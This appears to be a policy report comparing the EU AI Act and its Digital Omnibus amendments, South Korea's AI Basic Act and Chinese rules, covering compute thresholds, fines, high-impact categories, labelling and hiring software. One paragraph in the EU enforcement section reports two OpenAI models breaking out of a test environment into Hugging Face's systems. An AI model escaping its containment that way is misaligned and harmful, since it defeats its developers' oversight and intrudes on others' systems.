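A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or number of users.

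Compute is useful as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss newer models that match older ones above it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate individual models below the threshold, which covers some of the remaining gap if its staff notice those models.

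Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details, but a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies them in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

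The code requires providers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and independently checking that the arrangements work. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which is hard to enforce, though the report uses practice in other safety-critical industries to make the phrase more concrete.

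Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard. Only a standard brings a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on everyone through a further legal act. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act.

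### The Commission's new powers over models

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission supervises models after launch, so a provider doesn't have to wait for its approval to launch one. This is the main difference from filing in China.

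The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. According to Yicai, the office has also opened channels for public complaints, complaints from companies that build on a model, and confidential reports from people who work with AI providers.

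An incident in July showed how much EU officials still depended on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". The EU could not yet fine model providers, so the episode is a poor test of how the law works now, but it suggests that a duty to report incidents is of limited use without officials who follow it up.

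It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough such officials. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU budget. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

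### Regulators and fines

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a model developer's chatbot, while a national authority would usually supervise a school's tutoring tool that runs on another company's model. National authorities still supervise some systems that meet the criteria for AI Office supervision, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

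For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how its AI works. It must give the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. If the company offers to change its conduct, the office can make that promise binding and close the case. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

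This concentration should help companies that sell in all 27 member states, because they deal with one regulator. It also avoids some of the weakness at national level. Yicai reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A person harmed by an AI system in a country without a working authority may have nobody to complain to.

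The Act sets these ceilings for fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the higher figure applies. A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, about 200 times the maximum of 10 million yuan under China's Cybersecurity Law. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, the lower figure applies in the first three rows. The Omnibus extended that rule to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 staff, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine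 of at most €3 million for breaching a high-risk duty, down from €15 million.

### Sandboxes, trials and relief for small firms

Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. A company agrees a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its product under supervision for a limited time. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The company can use the written results to help show that its product complies, which may be more useful to a start-up than the protection from fines.

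The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. Sandboxes take time and staff from both regulators and companies, so they can help only a small share of companies. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of places.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. They submit a test plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. Tests can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants must usually give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Omnibus extended such tests, previously limited to Annex III uses, to products such as medical devices. It also lets member states allow them for cars, aircraft and other products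 with their own safety regimes.

The remaining relief mostly concerns paperwork. SMEs and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept. Most SMEs can also simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only the smallest firms could do. The Act supports innovation mainly by making its requirements easier to meet, while the EU provides money and computing power through separate programmes such as its AI Factories.

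### The Digital Omnibus and the dispute over delay

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

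| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
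| Transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026; since 2 December for marking by generative systems already on sale in August |
| National sandboxes | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Not yet; from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Not yet; from 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for products. An AI component that serves only convenience, efficiency or a similar purpose no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would not count, but software that controls the doors probably would. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also remove duties under the Act where another product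 law already gives the same protection.

Two smaller changes affect many more companies. The staff training requirement is now a duty to support AI literacy, and companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Deployers, as well as providers of systems that aren't high-risk, may now process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. This could reveal hidden discrimination, but more organisations will hold data about people's health, religion or ethnicity.

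The law's backers argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply on time. According to the Omnibus, delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also describes lower burdens and competitiveness as aims of the Commission's proposal. The argument about standards is stronger, because a company that had guessed at the meaning of "sufficiently representative" data in August 2026 might have had to redo its work when the standard came out.

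Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, saw the proposal as deregulation. They objected to the delay and to the Commission's plan to abolish registration for providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept registration, with a shorter form, but approved the delay. People who apply for jobs, loans or benefits will wait 16 months longer for protections the EU had promised them, because of failures by standards bodies and governments. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply in the meantime, but they don't require a provider to test its system before selling it.

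In ALFIE's article *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy professor Philip Haynes attributes the changes to a growing political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The final law relaxed duties for most companies, but it also added a ban and gave the AI Office more powers over the largest ones. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another delay.

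The postponement also affects older systems. The high-risk duties won't apply to a system that went on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling identical ones without new certification. A company could launch a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may often be short for private systems, because most AI products change frequently, but it gives companies a reason to keep an outdated system when a redesign would serve customers better.

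## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI have applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due to start. The EU postponed its duties because companies were not ready, while South Korea kept its date but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has mostly suspended investigations and fines for at least a year.

The law's full title is the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Its first article aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The article also calls for the "sound development" of AI, a phrase close to China's "healthy development".

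### From nineteen bills to one law

The Korean government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019. Lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the National Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) attributes the merged bill's failure largely to its principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups opposed the principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) in 2021 against copying the EU and now serves on the presidential AI committee, which wants to amend the Act.

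In the next Assembly, members filed 19 new bills. Five came from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). A committee merged them in November 2024 and changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". The contested principle was dropped during the review. Before the final vote on 26 December, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill first and fixing its unfinished parts later.

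At the end of December 2025, before the Act took effect, the Assembly passed an amendment that mostly expanded support for the industry. Part of it took effect with the Act in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. On 13 October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that another amendment had passed. It requires organisations that build training data through government projects to share the data on a state platform, AI Hub.

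Park sees the mixture of support and regulation as a political bargain. MSIT officials suggested informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for helping the industry, and that they needed regulatory clauses to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. This would help explain why lawmakers left so much of the regulatory part unclear.

### Support for the industry

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, describes South Korea as the first country to combine national AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation in a single statute. Industrial policy takes up the most space. Judging by the article headings of the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), 17 articles concern AI technology and industry, while only six set out duties for companies.

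Every three years, MSIT must draw up a national AI plan with other ministries. The first, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT, 2026), runs from 2026 to 2028. Its goal is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It covers 12 fields, including computing infrastructure, domestic models, specialist training, regulatory reform and the use of AI in industry, government and the regions.

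The president chairs the committee, which includes ministers and outside experts, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The first amendment added the word "Strategy" to its name. An opinion article, IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, interprets this as a shift from oversight to economic growth. The name change is weak evidence of such a shift, and the committee's recent work is more mixed. On 6 November 2026 it approved seven task forces. One will plan how to collect at least a trillion tokens of training data, and another will test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and chips, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Others deal with cyber resilience and preparing the country for superintelligence.

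The Act also provides for government support for technical standards, data centres, test facilities, regional clusters, start-ups and small firms, and incentives to attract foreign specialists. Under provisions that took effect in July, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods or services. The draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) would make a product eligible once the industry's statutory association confirms that it uses AI, and would let MSIT add others. A small company may value this preference more than a grant, because a government contract brings in revenue and helps to attract other customers. But officials only have to consider the product, and the association's confirmation does not show that it works well.

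The state can also pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who find them hard to use. The draft decree defined this group broadly to include disabled people, people aged 65 or over, job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. Ministries can ask the state's venture capital agency to plan investments in AI start-ups. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's approval and receive state support for them.

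The Act also provides the legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, which researches AI safety. The Ministry of Science and ICT assigned the institute to prepare the guideline on the most capable systems. When the Act passed, the ministry presented the institute and the presidential committee as parts of its system for promoting AI (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024).

### Who counts as an AI business operator

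The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which are companies, individuals and public bodies that develop and provide AI, or that offer products and services using AI someone else developed. Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that foreign companies are covered if their systems may affect users in South Korea. The Act does not cover AI for defence and national security.

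MSIT's most important decision about the law was to treat a company that uses AI in its own business as a "user" whom the Act protects, which frees the company from an operator's duties. MSIT made this decision in its guidelines, which don't bind courts.

Park illustrates the effect with software for recruiting staff:

| Party | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as MSIT interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the software | Provider with high-risk duties | Operator with high-impact duties |
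| Start-up that resells it unchanged | Distributor with lighter duties | Operator with high-impact duties |
| Employer that uses it | Deployer with high-risk duties | User, protected |
| Job applicant | Affected person, protected | Affected person, mostly unprotected |

A small reseller can therefore have duties towards a large employer that could easily protect itself through a contract, but nobody has to tell the applicant that software assessed them. Article 3 of the Act lets people affected by AI ask for an explanation where one is technically and reasonably feasible, but applicants are unlikely to ask if they don't know the employer used AI.

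Systems that companies build for themselves create a larger gap. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that develops its own AI to screen loan applications (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank gives its customers loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could conclude that it doesn't "provide" AI and has no duties under the Act. Kang did not say that this reading was correct, and wants the government to rule it out. But MSIT's guideline makes the reading plausible, because it excludes companies that only offer the results of AI as a product or service.

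If the bank bought the same software, the seller would have high-impact duties. A bank might therefore save money by building its own system, which would receive less scrutiny. The EU avoids this problem by treating a bank that builds and uses its own system as both provider and deployer.

According to Park, MSIT excluded business users because it feared burdening the whole economy. That concern is reasonable for the rules on generative AI, since almost every large company uses it, but less convincing for high-impact AI, where the Act already limits the duties to sensitive fields. Park also doubts that courts would accept MSIT's interpretation, because an operator that "uses" AI more naturally describes the bank or the employer. A company that relies on the guideline therefore takes some legal risk.

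### When AI is high-impact

The Act names ten fields in which AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights is high-impact, and the enforcement decree can add more. MSIT's guideline narrows most of them, as Park's summary shows:

| Field in the Act | What MSIT's guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water (two fields) | Fully automated supply |
| Health care | Services in which medical professionals can't actively intervene |
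| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and lending | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Highly automated cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains and certain facilities |
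| Public-sector decisions, such as eligibility for services | Certain fully automated services |
| Assessment of pupils | Level tests, records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

The words "fully automated" exclude a large share of today's products, because a person usually makes or approves the final decision. MSIT said in January that few existing uses would qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without human help at least under set conditions. It described the rules as preparation for future risks. In the EU, by contrast, software that scores job applicants will rarely be exempt just because a recruiter makes the final decision.

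Kang pointed out that if an employee consults an AI system's score before rejecting a loan, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Kang also found it unclear whether the lending category covers insurance pricing and automated investment, or whether the hiring category covers other personnel decisions.

Each operator must decide before launch whether its product is high-impact. An operator that is unsure can ask MSIT to confirm, and the ministry can consult a committee of experts. The draft decree set a 30-day procedure for this, according to Asia Business Daily. The Act doesn't require a company to publish its own conclusion, but an EU provider that decides its system is not high-risk must enter it in a public database.

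A company that sells fully automated hiring software must run a risk management plan, which under the guideline means identifying, evaluating and dealing with risks and putting a team in charge. The company must plan how to explain the software's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. It also needs a plan for protecting users, people to supervise the software, and records of what the software has done. The guideline divides some of this work between companies. For example, the developer prepares the information behind an explanation, and the reseller gives the explanation to the customer.

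Several of these tasks are difficult for a developer that doesn't run the system. Under the guideline, developers should monitor products in use, collect feedback and arrange training, but Park argues that they often have no contact with the people affected and no way to intervene. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case because the developer may not know who uses them. The guideline also leaves unclear whether a general-purpose model can itself be high-impact.

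None of these duties requires an outside assessor or official permission before launch. MSIT can only recommend the detailed measures in its notice, and companies that take equivalent steps also comply. The decree removes some or all of the duties for digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships that comply with their own sector's laws. The Act may therefore add few duties for self-driving cars, MSIT's clearest example of high-impact AI.

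Operators must also "endeavour" to assess how a high-impact product affects people's basic rights. This is the one duty for high-impact AI that clearly protects affected people as well as users, but operators face no penalty for skipping it. The incentive is that government bodies must give priority to assessed products when they buy, so a company that sells only to private employers has much less reason to do an assessment.

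### Notices and labels

The transparency rules apply to far more companies. An operator must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI. Under the decree, this notice can appear on the packaging, in the terms of use, in a manual, on the screen or in a shop. An earlier draft exempted an operator's internal AI and services that obviously use AI from the notice requirement, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

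Operators must also label generative AI output. The Act contains two largely overlapping clauses on this, which Park attributes to a drafting error. MSIT made them workable by distinguishing between content that stays inside a service and content that leaves it. While a picture remains in a chatbot's window, the service's name or logo on the screen is enough. Once the user downloads it, the file needs either a mark people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark with at least one visible or audible notice.

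The rule is stricter for deepfakes, which are artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from real ones. They must always have a label that people can perceive, even if they also have a machine-readable mark. Artists and film-makers may place the label where it doesn't spoil the work.

People can easily remove visible labels by cropping an image or trimming a clip. The Act places no duty on ordinary users who do this, although Park holds such users responsible for most deepfakes. China's labelling measures also cover users and platforms, so someone still has a duty after the content leaves the AI service. Park would replace the compulsory visible mark with a voluntary scheme of invisible marks that platforms can detect. But that technology is still maturing, and until platforms can read the marks reliably, viewers would have even less help recognising AI-generated content.

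### The largest systems

The Act's safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rough formula for language models, a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

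Operators of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to MSIT. These duties are similar to the EU's, but it is easier to fall outside the Korean rules. A system must meet all three conditions to be covered, so one trained with less computing power is exempt even if it is equally dangerous. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate models below the EU's threshold.

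No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park was writing in early 2026, so the safety duties placed almost no burden on domestic developers. For comparison, Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Park also criticises the focus on training compute, because newer systems can improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them.

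On 3 August 2026, ten lawmakers including Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed a different test. Their bill would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. This could cover dangerous models below the numerical threshold, but it would also give officials much more discretion.

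### Representatives for foreign companies

Foreign companies without an address in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government for them if they meet any one of several conditions. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year. A company may also need a representative if MSIT has fined it for ignoring an order. The user threshold matters most for popular free services, which could otherwise have many Korean users but nobody in the country for MSIT to contact.

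### Fines and the grace period

MSIT can investigate when it learns of a possible breach or receives a complaint about one. Its next step depends on the duty, as DLA Piper and Park describe:

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| No domestic representative | Fine |
| Breach of labelling, safety or high-impact duties | Order to correct or stop; fine if the company ignores it |
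| No impact assessment | No order or fine |

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. That is slightly more than a Chinese departmental rule can usually impose and far below the EU's ceilings. For a foreign company at the threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue, it would be 0.3% of that revenue. An order to stop would cost most companies much more.

The penalties don't closely match the seriousness of the breach. MSIT can fine a company immediately for failing to mention that its chatbot uses AI, but if a company sells automated hiring software without any human oversight, MSIT must order it to fix the problem before fining it.

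Even these penalties are mostly on hold during a grace period that began with the Act in January 2026 and lasts at least a year. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the grace period covers both investigations and fines, and that MSIT set up a support desk to help companies prepare. MSIT will still investigate exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The IAPP article calls the grace period "multi-year", but the government has promised only the first year, so it could end in January 2027 or continue.

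The arrangement was a compromise over timing. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for US technology companies, had asked for enforcement to be suspended for at least six months, and preferably a year. It argued that companies couldn't prepare in time because the decree and some 400 pages of guidelines would be finalized only weeks before the Act took effect. A bill by lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a would have delayed enforcement by three years, but it failed to win support in committee. The Human Rights Commission opposed postponement.

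*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 MSIT rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties but promised to enforce them flexibly. This gave companies roughly the pause they had asked for and still let the government say that the Act had started on time.

The exception for human rights violations could matter if MSIT interprets it broadly, since a discriminatory lending system might then qualify. But MSIT would first have to hear about the problem, and the people best placed to complain may not know that AI was involved.

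### Ten months of guidance

Few investigations are expected, so evidence from the Act's first ten months is more useful for judging how companies understood the Act than how well it protects people. Amazon's cloud business considers the emphasis on guidance over punishment a useful reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). Amazon has an interest in light enforcement, but guidance can also be the better use of a regulator's time while companies are still learning the rules.

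The guidance hasn't settled the main question, which is what counts as high-impact AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) found in July that industry was still unsure, and lawyers made the same complaint in November. Start-ups had objected to the burden before the Act took effect, and many were neither aware of its requirements nor ready for them. MSIT responds that it has kept regulation to the necessary minimum and offers examples, a help desk and a confirmation procedure. This support probably works for a company with a typical product, but a start-up with an unusual one may still have to pay a lawyer or wait for MSIT's answer.

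Civic groups think the Act is too weak. The lawyers' association Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two digital-rights groups wanted EU-style bans on the most harmful practices, which the Act lacks, and stronger protection for people affected by AI. In the debate over the draft decree, civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

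MSIT calls the Act a tool for managing risk and denies that it is excessive regulation. Other Korean laws still apply, so using AI to invade someone's privacy or distribute illegal content can be an offence. They offer less protection against practices such as social scoring or reading employees' emotions, which the EU had to ban specifically.

The companies and the civic groups can both be right. A start-up may spend weeks finding out that its product isn't high-impact, which does nothing for the people the product affects. Clearer categories would help the start-up, but would protect those people only if the law also gave someone a duty towards them.

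### Proposals to amend the Act

The presidential committee accepted many of these criticisms. In its national plan, it found that the regulatory clauses and draft rules lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' rules. The committee had considered delaying the Act but chose amending it afterwards as a "second-best" solution. It told MSIT to make the law protect "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. MSIT planned to start a task force on improvements in February 2026, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

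Lawmakers have moved faster. 안 reported that they introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, all still pending in early August. Some would relax the Act, including one that would remove the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as colour correction. Others would extend it, for example by making companies set limits on what an AI agent may do. A bill from the left-wing Progressive Party would classify AI that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would bring the Korean rules closer to the EU's by splitting the labelling duty, with developers responsible for the machine-readable mark and service companies for the visible one.

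Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. On 6 November the presidential committee set principles for handling such proposals. It wants ministries to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김. It would rather give companies clearer standards than additional duties. It would still legislate quickly if misuse of AI created a real danger to life or basic rights that existing law couldn't handle. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said companies should be able to predict the rules and the public should feel safe, according to Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026).

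These principles may conflict with the committee's earlier instructions to MSIT. Protecting job applicants and borrowers properly would probably require giving employers and banks duties that MSIT's guideline now exempts them from. The committee could call this a clarification, since Park and others think the Act was always meant to cover those companies, but banks would see it as a new duty.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, make the division of duties more urgent. At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act doesn't adequately cover compensation or the division of liability between a developer and the company running the system. An agent can take many steps in a short time, so Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. Requiring human approval for every step would defeat the purpose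 of using an agent, while checking only at the end may be too late. Jeong therefore suggested deciding in advance which actions need approval, but warned against adding rules before the government has assessed their costs.

From 28 February 2027, a separate law on AI and data in public administration will require public bodies to carry out impact assessments, making them the first AI users with a firm duty to assess their systems. Park suggests limiting the Basic Act's assessment duty to public bodies at first, which would spare private companies the cost but delay assessments of the AI that private employers and banks use on applicants.

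## Three AI products under the three systems

This section compares the EU, South Korea and China by applying their rules, as they stand in December 2026, to three invented products: software that ranks job applicants, a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A dagger (†) marks each answer for China that a national AI law could change, usually because a scholars' draft or a local draft already contains a different rule.

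### Software that ranks job applicants

A developer sells software that scores job applicants from their CVs. An employer uses it on 500 applications for one job. A recruiter interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and the other 480 get a rejection email although nobody has read their applications.

In the EU, this software is high-risk. The high-risk list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The developer can't rely on the exemptions for minor tasks, because scoring people is profiling. The developer must meet the full high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, unless it puts the software on the market before then and never significantly changes the design.

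For now, the Act mainly limits which features the developer can add. A version that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work, if courts treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

From December 2027, the employer will have a deployer's duties on instructions, oversight and logs, and must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the employer has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. Most private employers won't have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights. If the employer also used the software to decide promotions, it would have to inform the affected staff and their representatives first.

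Human oversight may achieve little if the recruiter looks only at the top 20. Anyone wrongly rejected would be among the other 480, so a careful employer would also have someone read a sample of those applications.

Shin & Kim note that AI used in recruitment can be high-impact in South Korea, but MSIT's guideline covers only fully automated hiring. The developer can argue that the hiring isn't fully automated because a recruiter chooses whom to hire, while a rejected applicant can reply that the software alone decided the outcome for 480 people. Both readings are plausible, and the developer can ask MSIT to confirm which one applies.

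If the software is high-impact, the developer must meet the Act's duties for such systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says one of these duties is to try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before building the AI into a product. MSIT interprets the Act as placing no duties on the employer.

China has no special category for hiring software.† The developer doesn't have to file it, because only employers use it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the law firm Han Kun (2026), lists ranking algorithms among those that the 2022 recommendation rules cover. Those rules concern online information services, so they could apply to a recruitment website that ranks candidates but probably not to software on an employer's own system.

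Most of the Chinese duties therefore fall on the employer, under the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021. Before using personal information for automated decisions, the employer must assess the effect on the people concerned. It must keep a record of the assessment for at least three years, make the decision-making transparent and ensure that the results are fair.

A national law could shift some of this work to the developer. The Zhejiang scholars' draft presumes that employment tasks are high-impact. Liaowang reports that Hangzhou's draft regulation would require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explainability and to tell users how the algorithm works and what its limitations are. Hangzhou's approach suits hiring better than leaving everything to the employer, who usually can't see how the software weighs a CV.

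### What a rejected applicant can demand

If the applicant in 21st place wants to know why the software ranked them there, their strongest rights today come from data protection law: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and China's PIPL.

| The applicant wants to | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software was involved | GDPR, for fully automated decisions; AI Act from December 2027 | Employer must publish its criteria and procedures for fully automated decisions | Employer must be transparent about automated decision-making |
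| Get an explanation | GDPR, for fully automated decisions; AI Act also where a person decides using the software's output | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, if the decision greatly affects the applicant |
| Refuse a decision made by software alone | Yes, unless a contract requires it, the law allows it or the applicant explicitly agreed | Yes, with similar exceptions | Yes, with no listed exceptions |
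| Have a person reconsider | Yes, when the employer relies on a contract or consent | Employer must respond, for example through human review, unless it has a good reason not to | No express right† |

*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025) describes the Korean provision as giving people a right to consent and a right to know. If an employer puts a consent box on its application form, applicants who tick it may lose the right to refuse an automated decision, but they can still ask for an explanation.

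The applicants' rights depend largely on whether the software decided alone. An employer could have a recruiter click "reject" 480 times and then say that a person made every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would probably cover a hiring score. In South Korea, the rights apply only to decisions by "completely automated" systems, which leaves employers more room for this tactic.

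From December 2027, the AI Act's right to an explanation will let applicants in such cases ask what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers significant decisions that an employer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person has the final say.

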